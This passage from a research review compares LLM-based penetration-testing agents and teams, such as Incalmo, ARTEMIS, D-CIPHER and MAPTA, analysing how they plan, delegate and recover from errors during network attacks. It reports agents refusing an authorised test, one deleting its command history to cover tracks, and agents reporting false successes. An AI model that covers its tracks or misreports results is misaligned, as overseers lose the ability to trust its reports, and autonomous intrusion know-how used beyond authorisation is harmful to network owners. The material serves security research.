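| PentestGPT | The status of a task and the choice of the next one | Entries higher up the tree, unless a person edits them |
| CheckMate | The known facts, and so the available actions | Facts already recorded, and the set of predefined actions |
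| Bouchari and colleagues' full design | The next action | The plan from the start of the run |

CheckMate's planner is the most systematic of the three, but the algorithm that Wang and colleagues publish adds facts and never removes them. If the language model misreads a file and records that a password belongs to the administrator, every login method that needs an administrator's password becomes available. The planner won't repeat an action, but logging in through a different tool may count as a different action, so it could try all of these methods first. It would eventually move on to other lines of attack, but the false fact would remain. Explicit preconditions ensure only that a plan follows logically from the recorded facts, so they don't prevent errors caused by a false one.

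Bouchari and colleagues say that separating planning from execution lets the executor follow the plan without repeated re-planning, which should reduce wavering between approaches. In their full design, the planner identified the right vulnerability in 23 of the 30 tasks, and the system solved 19 of these. At least three of the other four needed a browser. In the seven tasks where the planner missed the vulnerability, no run succeeded. The agent could tell that a plan had failed and stop, but there is no sign that it ever replaced a wrong plan with a right one.

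The plan may not have caused these failures, because the simpler designs could change direction at any time and still failed on the same seven tasks, as did Claude Code. The models probably didn't recognise these vulnerabilities under any scaffold, and a second plan from the same planner might have been just as wrong. Several of the tasks involved flaws in an application's business logic, which require an attacker to understand how the application is supposed to work, but the agents kept looking for standard technical weaknesses.

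## Comparisons of whole systems: teams of specialist agents

The managing agent in a specialist team sees little of the work it delegates, so its chances of noticing and fixing an error depend on what the specialists report.

### What passes between a manager and a specialist

Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *D-CIPHER*, describe these handovers in detail. Their system solves capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles with a hidden flag like XBOW's. The puzzles include cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs as well as attacks on websites, so they overlap only partly with penetration testing. A handover in D-CIPHER works like this:

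1. The planner, which acts as the manager, explores the challenge briefly, makes a plan and writes a description of one task.
2. A new executor starts with the details of the challenge, the task description and some standard advice for that type of puzzle. It gets nothing from earlier executors' conversations unless the planner has put it in the description.
3. The executor works on the task. Its context keeps its own reasoning but only the last few actions and results.
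4. When it has finished or is stuck, it writes a summary, which is all that the planner receives.
5. The planner revises its plan and delegates the next task. If no summary arrives, the planner gets a warning and can try the same task again with revised instructions.

Suppose the manager has mistaken the accounts department's password for the administrator's and sends a specialist to log in with it. The login fails. If the specialist reports that the password came from a file belonging to accounts, the manager can correct its mistake. If the specialist reports only that the login failed, the manager may send a second specialist to try another tool, with a clean context but no evidence that the password is the problem.

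Udeshi and colleagues compare a puzzle where the handover worked with one where it failed. In the first, executors analysed a program in stages, the planner passed on what each had found, and the last executor got the flag. In the second, every new executor had to re-examine files that the previous one had produced, which eventually led to errors. EnIGMA, an earlier single agent, solved the second puzzle by refining one script over several attempts. This kind of repair needs the details of the last failure, which a summary may leave out.

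The scoring in D-CIPHER does not detect one kind of handover failure. Only the planner can submit a flag, but the researchers also counted a challenge as solved if the correct flag appeared anywhere in any agent's conversation. The system would therefore get credit even if an executor found the flag and failed to report it.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes two further risks. If the agents always act in a fixed order and nothing monitors them, an error at one stage carries over into the next. If the manager chooses freely among specialists, the team can adapt better, but a single false belief in the manager can misdirect the whole team.

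### The 2024 study of specialist teams

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first such teams for attacking websites. A planner explores the site and decides which kinds of vulnerability to look for and where. A team manager then picks from six specialists, most of which each focus on a different kind of web vulnerability. The manager can use the results of earlier runs to instruct the next specialist. Each specialist has a tailored prompt, suitable tools and five or six documents that the researchers chose by hand.

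The team, which ran on GPT-4, attacked 14 real vulnerabilities published after the model's training cutoff. The paper calls these vulnerabilities "zero-day" because the agents received no description of them. In the paper's revised version, the team succeeded in 18% of runs and exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five runs. The other percentages below are calculated from the ratios that Zhu and colleagues report.

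| Design | Success in one run | Success at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 18% | 42% |
| Team without documents | about 9% | about 34% |
| Team with one general agent instead of specialists | about 9% | about 21% |
| Specialists chosen at random, without the hierarchy | about 1% | about 7% |
| Single GPT-4 agent | about 4% | about 21% |

The figures for randomly chosen specialists would correspond to one successful run out of 70, so the specialist has to be chosen sensibly. The specialists and their documents also seem to matter, but with only 14 vulnerabilities, a difference of seven percentage points is a single vulnerability.

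The team's success rate is about four times the single agent's with one run, but only two times with five runs. Fresh starts evidently make up for part of what the single agent lacks. A team run also includes several fresh starts. In one run that Zhu and colleagues describe, the manager called three specialists, and each made three attempts. The first specialist stopped early on its first attempt, exploited a different flaw on its second, and found the intended one on its third. The second specialist began all three attempts with the same failed attack on the login page, apparently because it had no memory of earlier attempts. The manager then gave the third specialist a narrower task, aimed at the administration page that the others had reached, and it succeeded on its first attempt.

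The narrower instruction is the best evidence in the study that a manager can use earlier results to change direction. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a single agent struggled to switch from one type of attack to another. Zhu and colleagues say their hierarchy resolves this problem, but they support the claim with run descriptions and don't count how often either system moved on from an attack that wasn't working. Better first choices could also explain much of the ablation's results, since a specialist with the right documents is less likely to make a mistake.

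### Removing parts of D-CIPHER

D-CIPHER's planner is easier to assess because Udeshi and colleagues ran the system without it. They also ran it without the auto-prompter, an agent that explores the challenge first and writes the planner's opening instructions. These are the results on NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 challenges:

| Design | Solved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Solved with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
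| Full D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| Without the auto-prompter | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Without the planner | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| Earlier single-agent baseline | 13.0% | 6.0% |

The planner added ten solved challenges with Claude but only three with GPT-4o. Slightly reducing the randomness of GPT-4o's output also lowered the full system's total by three, so the planner's benefit with GPT-4o could easily be noise. The gain with Claude is more convincing, but this ablation removed the planner, the summaries and the fresh contexts together, so it can't show whether the planner corrected errors or the executors made fewer of them.

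A strong planner evidently couldn't make up for weaker executors. When Udeshi and colleagues kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the planner but used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for the executors, the share solved fell to 13%, the same as the single-agent baseline on Sonnet.

The auto-prompter is a clear case of a handover that spreads an error. Without it, the Claude version solved more than twice as many challenges that involve exploiting compiled programs. Udeshi and colleagues examined five challenges that the system solved only without the auto-prompter. In one, a piece of encoded text misled the auto-prompter, and its instructions made the planner and executors concentrate on the wrong part of the program. In two others, it gathered too little information to write useful instructions. The planner could have explored for itself and rejected the bad instructions, but it didn't recover in these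 cases.

### A separate check on claimed success

An agent may stop trying if it mistakes a failed attack for a successful one. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, eight of the 13 frameworks reported an incorrect flag on at least one task, sometimes because they mistook similar-looking text for the real flag. Some stopped the attack as a result. Switching to stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did not eliminate the problem.

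David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, give this check to a separate agent. Their system, MAPTA, has three roles:

- The coordinator chooses the strategy and either acts itself or delegates.
- One or more sandbox agents carry out narrower tasks. Each has its own conversation, but they share one computing environment, so files and credentials that one agent has saved remain available to the others.
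- The validation agent receives a proposed exploit, runs it and returns a pass or fail with evidence, such as data that it obtained or a change that it caused.

The check tests whether an attack works instead of relying on a judgement that it should. It can expose an error that the coordinator would otherwise miss, but the coordinator must still find and fix the cause to recover. David and Gervais acknowledge that a real vulnerability may fail validation if it depends on the application being in a different state.

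MAPTA solved 76.9% of the 104 XBOW tasks, but this result doesn't measure the value of its team or its validator, because in those tests the coordinator worked alone and the flag served as the check. Dhakal and colleagues point out that even the coordinator's contribution is uncertain without a comparison with a plain agent on the same model.

David and Gervais ran the full team only on ten open-source applications, with access to the source code. It reported 19 vulnerabilities in six of them, 14 of high or critical severity, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. But they didn't run the team on the same applications without the validation agent, and they don't report how many claims that agent rejected or how often a rejection led to a working exploit.

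### ARTEMIS on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared ten professionals, six existing agents and the researchers' own team of agents, ARTEMIS, on a university's working computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. Everyone started with the access of an ordinary student. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first ten.

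ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps a task list and notes and can start any number of sub-agents. A module writes new expert instructions for each task, rather than choosing from a fixed set of specialists. A triager reviews each reported vulnerability for relevance, tries to reproduce it and rates its severity. To run for hours, the system periodically summarises its progress, clears its context and resumes.

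Lin and colleagues ran ARTEMIS in two configurations. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several models as the supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Their scoring system gives more points for severe or technically difficult vulnerabilities, and for exploiting a vulnerability rather than only confirming it.

| Tester | Running time counted | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
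| Best professional | up to 10 hours | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 10 hours | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 10 hours | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | under 20 minutes | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | just under 2 hours | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | just under 2 hours | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The stronger ARTEMIS configuration came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 configuration beat five of them, while Codex on the same model beat two and CyAgent, a simpler single-agent system, beat none. The other three existing agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance. ARTEMIS ran on the same models as the two agents that refused, so part of its lead over existing agents came from attempting the task.

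Lin and colleagues attribute the differences between the three GPT-5 systems that produced findings to their scaffolds. That seems right in that all three used the same model, but ARTEMIS also worked at least 30 times as long as Codex. Codex stopped because it treated the task as finished, and nobody restarted it to see whether it would find more. The ability to keep working is a benefit of the ARTEMIS scaffold, but a simple program that restarted Codex with a list of unexplored hosts might provide some of that benefit.

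Results on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, support this reading. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference of about one task, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They hadn't expected much gain on single-host puzzles because the scaffold helps organise work in a large environment but adds no security knowledge. If the scaffold had greatly improved recovery from ordinary errors, it would probably have shown some improvement on Cybench too.

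On the live network, ARTEMIS benefited from pursuing many lines of attack at once. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent on that target, with up to eight running at a time and nearly three on average. One of the professionals noticed a vulnerable server that others reported, but never returned to it. Starting a sub-agent immediately prevents this kind of omission, and doesn't require an error to trigger it.

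The triager did not make ARTEMIS as reliable as the professionals. In the two configurations, 18% and 45% of submissions were invalid, compared with about 3% of the professionals' combined submissions. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server had returned a response code that normally means success, but the server had sent it back to the login page. The triage stage was designed to reproduce findings but let this false report through, and a second agent is a weak check if it accepts the same misleading evidence as the first.

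Moving on quickly was also a disadvantage. Eight of the professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a remote-access device. ARTEMIS found minor configuration faults on the same device, submitted them and moved on. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about this vulnerability and three others it had missed. It found each of the four at least once, but succeeded in only eight of the 20 combinations of vulnerability and hint level. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising promising vulnerabilities than exploiting them. Better error recovery wouldn't have solved this problem, because no error had indicated that the agent was missing anything.

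ARTEMIS did get past one obstacle that stopped the professionals. An old server had a web page that modern browsers would not load, and the professionals gave up on it. Both ARTEMIS configurations reached the page with a command-line tool and exploited the server. This may count as recovery, but the agents succeeded because of the tool, which a single agent could also have used.

The ARTEMIS study ran each configuration once and did not ablate the sub-agents, the triager or the session system. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would normally have blocked. The study is good evidence that a team of agents can do useful work on a real network, but weak evidence about which parts of the team account for its results.

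### Teams and single agents under common conditions

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* compares 13 open-source frameworks and two plain coding agents on the same 22 XBOW tasks. Each system attempts every task twice, using the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. A success earns two points on an easy task, three on a medium one and five on a hard one, so each system can score at most 130 points over its 44 runs. The numbers of successful runs below are calculated from the points at each difficulty.

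| System | Design | Points | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Explorer and parallel solvers | 88 | 34 |
| LuaN1ao | Planning, execution and reflection | 83 | 30 |
| XBow-Competition | Single agent in practice | 77 | 30 |
| SickHackShark | Team | 77 | 29 |
| Kimi CLI | Plain agent | 72 | 29 |
| Claude Code | Plain agent | 69 | 27 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 68 | 27 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Single agent in practice | 55 | 23 |
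| H-Pentest | Team with several planners | 48 | 20 |
| CHYing | Team | 40 | 17 |

XBow-Competition and CyberStrikeAI could call additional agents, but the logs show that they never did. Three of the six best frameworks therefore worked as single agents. Both plain agents outscored nine of the 13 frameworks, including several teams. The best system was a team, but teams as a group had no clear advantage, even on the hard tasks.

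Judging from the logs, a team can waste its extra agents. CHYing had one specialist for writing scripts and another with access to security tools, but its manager rarely called the one with the tools. H-Pentest had three planners, which sometimes gave the executor conflicting advice. A single agent avoids these problems because it chooses the next attempt itself and still has the evidence from the one that failed.

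The results also cast doubt on the 2024 design's use of documents. Zhu and colleagues' team of agents did worse without them, but three of six frameworks in the newer comparison scored significantly better when the researchers removed their knowledge bases. LuaN1ao rose from 83 to 90 points. Judging by the logs, the cause was mostly retrieved material that didn't match the target and steered the agent towards a false hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues had selected a few documents by hand for each specialist, which may be why theirs helped.

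The comparison has limits. XBOW's short tasks give a manager agent little to coordinate. The researchers mostly kept each framework's default step limit, so the systems used the same model but could take different numbers of steps. With two runs per task, a five-point lead may come from solving one hard task once.

### Recovery or wider search

CTFSOLVER succeeded with identical solvers rather than specialists. An explorer examines the site and suggests several lines of attack. The solvers then follow different suggestions at the same time, and when one succeeds, the system can stop the rest. If a solver gets stuck on a false theory, the team loses little time because another is already testing a different one.

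Suppose a website has four plausible attack paths and only one works. An agent that picks one at random and never gives up on it succeeds a quarter of the time, provided it makes no other mistakes. Under the same condition, a team of four such agents, each on a different path, always succeeds, even though three of them stay stuck. For someone who only wants to know whether the site is vulnerable, this is as good as one agent that can recover from a wrong choice. Using parallel agents works less well in a multi-host attack, where most paths are hidden at the start, and on a monitored network, where four simultaneous attacks are easier to notice than one.

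Parallel search and longer running times are the most likely explanations for much of the success of CTFSOLVER and ARTEMIS. Fresh contexts probably help too, mainly by preventing errors, but none of these studies measured the effect of fresh contexts separately from that of the rest of the team design. The evidence for error recovery consists of individual runs, such as the one in which the manager agent in Zhu and colleagues' system redirected its third specialist.

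A fairer test would give a single agent the same model and total computing budget as the team, with the budget split over several fresh starts, each trying a different line of attack. If the team still solved more tasks, the manager's use of the specialists' reports would be a more plausible cause. The researchers could test this by withholding those reports in some runs, so that the manager had to choose the next specialist without knowing why the last one failed.

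## Removing components: high-level actions in Incalmo

In most specialist teams, a language model manages other language models. Incalmo also has a managing model, but conventional code does nearly all the work below it. Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested several versions with parts removed or replaced. Two are especially useful together. One removed the high-level tasks but kept reliable code underneath, while the other kept the high-level tasks but replaced the code with language models.

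### How earlier systems failed on the same networks

Singer and colleagues began by running existing systems on ten MHBench networks and reading the logs to see why they failed. The best of these systems, ExpertPromptShell, is little more than a language model with a command line on an attack machine and a prompt that draws on expert advice. For each network, the researchers wrote a reference solution, which lists the tasks that lead to every critical asset and the commands that accomplish them. They then sorted ExpertPromptShell's commands in two steps:

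- A command was irrelevant if the reference solution never used that tool on that host, unless a manual check showed that it belonged to another valid route.
- A relevant command was incorrect if it had the wrong parameters or a syntax error.

Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of the commands were irrelevant, and ExpertPromptShell implemented 6–41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Bad choices were therefore more common than bad execution. If at least 47% of the commands were irrelevant, at most 53% were relevant, and getting 41% of those wrong would affect about 22% of the total. (One caption in the paper gives the 6–41% as a share of all tasks. Even then, the highest rate of incorrect commands would be below the lowest rate of irrelevant ones.)

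"Irrelevant" is a harsh label for some of these commands. ExpertPromptShell tried to guess passwords, looked for misconfigured files and attacked services that turned out to have no usable weakness, all of which a human tester without the solution might well do. Other commands are harder to defend, such as PentestGPT's attempts to cover its tracks by deleting the command history on its own attack machine. The percentages don't separate reasonable guesses from aimless ones.

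The error counts don't measure recovery either. An agent that gets the same scan wrong ten times in a row adds as many errors as one that makes ten different errors and fixes each on the next try. Singer and colleagues coded errors in this detail for only two networks, the ones where ExpertPromptShell had done best, so the mix may have been different on other networks.

Some of the other systems barely got far enough to need recovery. CAI, an open-source security agent, took nine commands to find the web servers on one network, then tried three unrelated exploits and gave up. PentestGPT gave up after at most six commands. In one case it found a web server and recommended looking for vulnerabilities, but didn't suggest how. According to an early version of the paper, a human operator entered only the concrete commands that PentestGPT provided. If it provided none, the operator asked once for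 a command and ended the trial if that didn't help. PentestGPT's short runs therefore partly reflect the rules of the test, which were stricter than in its 2023 evaluation, where testers filled some of the gaps with their own expertise.

When ExpertPromptShell made progress, it had two further problems. It often reran the exploit for each new command on a compromised machine instead of installing a program to keep the connection open, so an attack through several machines depended on every exploit in the chain continuing to work. It also kept every command's output in its context. One run of 108 commands ended with a context of 54,000 tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), and one command had returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think such long contexts probably made it hard for the model to keep to a plan.

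### Five tasks and the code beneath them

Incalmo's planner, a language model, requests one of five kinds of task instead of writing commands for the target. Each kind has its own piece of code, called a task agent, that carries it out.

| Task | What the planner decides | What the code works out |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Which network to examine, and from which machine | How to run the scan, and which services are vulnerable |
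| Move laterally | Which machine to take over next | Which known exploit fits, and how to keep control afterwards |
| Find information | Which machine to search | Where data and credentials are likely to be |
| Escalate privileges | On which machine to gain more control | Which known exploit fits |
| Exfiltrate data | Which data to take | The shortest route out of the network |

In the standard version, the task agents contain no language model. They look up known vulnerabilities in a library of exploits and follow fixed procedures. The planner requests tasks by writing short programs, so it can request many at once. In a run that Anthropic describes, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote a loop that took control of 48 database servers and copied the data from each.

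Three services support the planner and the task agents. The environment service keeps a database of hosts, services and credentials, and updates it as tasks return results. The planner can query this database, so it doesn't have to keep those facts in its context. The command-and-control service maintains contact with compromised machines. The attack-graph service suggests routes through the network.

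An attack graph is a map of what an attacker could do next from each position. Singer and colleagues define it as

*G* = (*S*, *A*, *S*₀, *S*_g), with *A* ⊆ *S* × *S*

Here *S* is the set of possible states, such as having control of a certain web server, and *A* is the set of actions that lead from one state to another. *S*₀ contains the starting states and *S*_g the goals. A complete attack is a path from a starting state that passes through every goal. The reference graph for the Equifax network has 246 states. Incalmo's service builds a partial graph using only what the agent has found so far, and searches it by brute force for possible routes to a given host.

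### A dead end on the Equifax network

The run on the Equifax network shows how the loop handles a dead end. The planner in this run, Claude Sonnet 4, started with a range of external addresses and the goal of taking data.

1. The planner requested a scan. The scanning agent found web servers and reported that attackers could exploit them remotely.
2. The planner chose one web server, and the lateral-movement agent took it over.
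3. The server turned out to be useless, because Incalmo couldn't use it to get any further into the network.
4. After exploring this path for a while, the planner requested the other web server, and the same agent took that over too.
5. A search of the second server found credentials for the databases in plain text.
6. The planner requested the databases, and then their data. The exfiltration agent worked out that the data had to go through a web server to reach the attacker's machine.

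Step 4 is about as easy as a recovery can be. Nothing had gone wrong technically, so there was no error to diagnose. The first scan had already found the other server, and trying it took one request to an agent that had just done the same job successfully. A shell agent in the same position would have had to remember that server, perhaps thousands of tokens after the scan, and then get a second exploit to work.

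Step 6 is different. The databases had no direct route to the attacker's machine. A shell agent might have tried a direct copy, failed, and had to find another route. Incalmo's code calculated the route beforehand, so the planner had no failure to recover from.

Singer and colleagues chose this run as an illustration. They don't report how often Incalmo reached a dead end across its trials, or how often it recovered.

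### Results on all 40 networks

In the main comparison, Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell on all 40 MHBench networks, both with Claude Sonnet 4 and the standard five trials per network. They didn't run the other systems on every network because of the expense. They estimated that testing nine systems with ten models on all 40 networks could have cost $270,000 and taken 937 days.

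| Result with Claude Sonnet 4 | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with at least one critical asset in any trial | 37 | 3 |
| Networks with at least one critical asset in all five trials | 28 | 0 |
| Networks with at least half of all critical assets, over five trials | 21 | 0 |
| Networks with every critical asset, over five trials | 9 | 0 |

The first row uses the lenient *Success* score, but the gap is too large to result from lenient scoring. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks, so repeated fresh starts can't account for most of its lead. ExpertPromptShell never acquired more than 24% of the critical assets on any network, even with all five trials combined.

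Incalmo was much better at obtaining some critical assets than at obtaining all of them. On 16 of the 37 networks where it succeeded, it acquired less than half of the critical assets over all its trials. In some cases the planner stopped after obtaining one asset, and in many trials it could have queried the attack-graph service for further paths but didn't. Stopping early has little to do with error recovery here, because the planner stopped after a success.

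The choice of model had a fairly small effect on Incalmo's results. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo on the ten networks from the failure study with ten models, ranging from small, cheap ones such as Gemini 1.5 Flash to Sonnet 4. Each model succeeded on between six and nine networks. With smaller models, Incalmo acquired every critical asset on five of the networks, while ExpertPromptShell did so on none, even with larger models. Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's abstractions matter more than model size. The narrow range of results also suggests that the decisions left to the planner are easy enough for a weak model to usually get right.

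A weak planner could still waste a lot of time. In one trial, Claude Haiku 3.5 took over all 15 external web servers on a network and then took them all over again, wasting 35 minutes, even though the services had a record of which machines it already controlled. The repetition did not ruin the run, since each takeover was a single request and no defender was watching, and the planner eventually reached the databases.

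### Taking the parts away

Three further experiments changed Incalmo itself. They used different numbers of networks and models, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

| Version of Incalmo | What the planner works with | What executes the tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Five high-level tasks and the services | Code | Success on 6–9 of 10 networks, depending on the model |
| Without high-level tasks | 19 low-level actions and the services | Code | No success on 10 networks with any of 10 models |
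| Without the information services for the planner | Five high-level tasks | Code, which still uses the services | Success on 1–5 fewer networks, depending on the model |
| With model-driven agents for all tasks | Five high-level tasks and the services | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | No success on 3 networks |

#### Without high-level tasks

In this version, the planner could still query the environment and the attack graph, but it had to build the attack from 19 predefined low-level actions, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit. These actions mirrored the library that Incalmo's agents use to build the high-level tasks. Although the planner therefore had working versions of most of the operations it needed and no longer had to write its own exploits, it still failed every time with every model.

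This is the strongest evidence that malformed commands weren't the main obstacle. If they had been, a menu of working operations should have removed much of the problem. The planner could still have supplied wrong details, such as the wrong host, but could hardly have got an exploit's syntax wrong.

This result is surprisingly bad, which is a reason for some caution. On the same ten networks, ExpertPromptShell with larger models succeeded on two with only an open command line. The version with 19 actions did worse, despite its tested exploits and database of the network. Perhaps the 19 actions were too restrictive, or the models found unfamiliar low-level actions harder to use than the ordinary commands they had seen in training. Singer and colleagues mention the result only briefly and don't describe how these runs failed, so it is unclear whether the planner chose useless actions, put useful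 ones in the wrong order or got stuck after the first failure.

#### Without the information services

Hiding the environment and attack-graph services from the planner hurt performance less. The planner kept its five tasks and still succeeded on some networks, but on one to five fewer than with the full system. The task agents still used both services, which let them look up a route or a matching vulnerability. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of letting the planner ask for stored information, not the benefit of storing it.

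The services let a planner look up the network, which may help it choose a better target in the first place or find an alternative more easily after a bad choice. The scores don't separate these two effects. They also don't show which service mattered, because both were hidden at once.

To illustrate the effect, the paper compares GPT-4o mini without the services, which succeeded on three networks, to GPT-4o with them, which succeeded on eight. Naming two different models may be an error in the text, but as written, some of the difference could come from the model rather than the services.

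#### With language models in place of code

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 acted as both the planner and the task agents. When the planner asked to take over a machine, for example, another instance of the model had to work out the low-level commands. That instance could still use services such as the one that keeps control of compromised machines. With all five agents replaced this way, Incalmo failed on all three test networks. Singer and colleagues say Sonnet 4 gave similar results.

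Replacing one agent at a time was much less harmful. With a model-driven agent for lateral movement and code for everything else, Incalmo acquired critical assets on all three networks, even though lateral movement includes running exploits, which ExpertPromptShell had often got wrong. Results for the other tasks depended on the network and the agent. Singer and colleagues list four of the five tasks as ones where the model-driven agents showed promise, leaving out finding information on a host.

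Moderate error rates in each agent could produce this pattern. Suppose each model-driven agent does its job well enough in 70% of runs. Replacing one agent with a model-driven version would then leave a 70% chance of success, but replacing all five would leave only 17% (0.7^5), even if the planner made no mistakes.

The setup also restricted recovery by allowing each model-driven agent at most ten exchanges per task, a limit meant to control costs. Some of these agents might have fixed their own errors with more exchanges, so the experiment shows only that they were unreliable within that limit.

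### Why the layer helps

Incalmo seems to need both high-level tasks and reliable execution, at least with the models in these tests. The two experiments that ended in complete failure each lacked only one of these. The planner either had to assemble the attack from low-level actions or had high-level tasks that were executed unreliably.

High-level tasks probably help largely because they remove decisions. A planner that calls a task to take over a server doesn't have to choose an exploit, adapt it, keep the connection open and read the raw output. In the toy model of an attack with *n* steps, this reduces *n*. If an attack takes 100 decisions and each has a 2% chance of ending it, the agent succeeds 13% of the time. If code makes 80 of those decisions without error, success rises to 67%, even though the model is still as likely to make a fatal mistake in each remaining decision. Real code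 sometimes fails, so the gain would be smaller in practice, but it wouldn't require better error recovery.

Removing decisions also gives the planner fewer chances to make irrelevant ones. For example, none of the five tasks involves deleting the attack machine's command history. The planner can still pick a useless server, as it did on the Equifax network, but it chooses from a short list of tasks that are usually worth doing in an attack.

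Incalmo's code may now handle some error recovery instead of the planner. The lateral-movement agent can search its library for exploits that match a machine's vulnerabilities and run them. If one fails and another works, the agent has recovered from an error but reports only the success to the planner. This recovery would be useful but limited, because the code can't determine that the machine was the wrong target.

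Anthropic compared two runs of Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the Equifax network, with and without Incalmo. With only a command line, the model spent a long time exploring its own attack machine. It failed to read some local files, concluded that it was in a "highly restricted environment" and gave up without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model scanned the network, took over a web server, found 48 sets of credentials and took data from all 48 databases.

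Anthropic suggests that the model had the necessary strategic reasoning but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. In the second run, the model went straight to the target network, so it never got stuck on its own machine and never had to overcome the false belief from the first run. On this evidence, Incalmo helped by keeping the model out of a situation it handled badly. The evidence is only one pair of runs with an old model, and Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack without Incalmo in two of five trials.

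None of the experiments measured recovery after an error. A study could measure it by recording, for every failed task, whether the code or the planner dealt with the failure and whether the attack then made progress. Singer and colleagues logged the planner's conversations, the tasks and the events each task produced, which provide much of the necessary data. The logs could also show how often the planner reached a dead end with and without the information services.

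### Known vulnerabilities and unfamiliar networks

Incalmo's code can exploit only weaknesses it has been prepared for. MHBench uses known vulnerabilities and common misconfigurations, and the task agents depend on a library that covers such cases. In a summary of earlier results on ten networks, Anthropic says the researchers built some of the tooling for these scenarios, and that attacks on real networks would require new tools. Part of the 37-to-3 result therefore comes from having the right exploits ready. The experiment with 19 low-level actions suggests that having these exploits was not sufficient, but it may well have been necessary.

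Fixed code can also fail in ways that the planner cannot repair. If a scanning agent doesn't recognise an unusual service, the service never enters the database, and the planner has no low-level commands to investigate it. A shell agent makes more errors but can try something that nobody anticipated. This kind of failure may explain why Incalmo stalled early on the live university network in the study by Lin and colleagues, though a single run on a much larger network can't establish the cause.

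The absence of defenders probably favours both systems, though it is hard to say which benefits more. Incalmo wastes fewer actions, but its task agents follow fixed procedures that a defender could learn to recognise, and the researchers didn't design them to avoid detection.

Incalmo failed completely on three networks. Each required scans from both outside and inside the network, because some vulnerable machines, such as a database management server, didn't show up from outside. The planner did not seem to take into account that a scan from a new position could give a different result. It had a scanning task and could have requested another scan from a machine it had taken over, so neither syntax nor a missing tool was the obstacle.

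On the Equifax network, the planner recovered from a dead end by choosing another server that the first scan had found. On these three networks, it would have had to treat the first scan as possibly incomplete and gather new evidence, a form of meaningful adaptation that Lohrasbi and colleagues describe. High-level tasks made the necessary action easy to request, but the planner didn't request it. Singer and colleagues propose improving the attack-graph service to account for which parts of a network can reach each other. This might well solve the problem, but it would move one more decision into the code and leave the planner no better at checking its assumptions about the network.

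## Removing components: persistent memory and search control

Incalmo's planner could look up everything its first scan had found, but on three networks it never scanned again from inside. A record helps an agent recover only if it contains the right facts and the agent uses them. Persistent memory is meant to supply those facts, and search control is meant to make the agent use them.

### How forgetting blocks recovery

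An agent often finds information long before it can use it. In the 2024 study *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, PentestGPT running on GPT-4o attacked a practice machine running SSH, a remote login service. By the time it obtained an SSH password, the model had forgotten that the service existed, and it failed that task. The researchers suspected that PentestGPT's design was the cause, because each module receives only the last five exchanges.

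An agent that forgets also loses its record of what has failed. If it forgets three failed logins, it has no reason to avoid a fourth. If it also forgets that the password came from a file in the accounts department, it loses the evidence that would explain the failures.

A larger context window helps less than its size suggests. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50 tasks in which the model had to follow one instruction after a long stretch of penetration-testing output. Accuracy was about 94% when the output filled no more than 40% of the window, but fell to 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%. In 42% of the failures above 40%, the model did not use relevant information from earlier in the context, and in another 31% it invented tool output. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

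Forgetting probably explains only part of the repetition in agents' runs. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) examined why three language models and three modular agents failed on practice machines. It attributed 68% of looping and repetition to the lack of a clear stop condition, 22% to modules that didn't share memory, and 10% to a tendency to repeat "safe" steps. If these figures are roughly right, improving memory alone would not prevent most loops.

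Forgetting may even have helped one model. In the 2024 study, Llama 3.1 405B did better than GPT-4o, although it forgot more and never remembered the target's address. GPT-4o tended to stay with one task even after five tries and after the researchers told it that its method wasn't working. The researchers guessed that Llama's forgetfulness made it more likely to change course. They also suspected that the human operators had helped Llama more, because its vague advice led the operators to ask it for clarification. The explanation based on forgetfulness is speculative, but GPT-4o's behaviour shows that an agent can repeat a failure that is still in its context.

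### Summaries, stores and fresh agents

Penetration-testing agents keep records in three main forms, and some systems combine them.

| Form | What the agent keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running summary | A condensed account of the run, which the model keeps rewriting | Details disappear as the model rewrites it |
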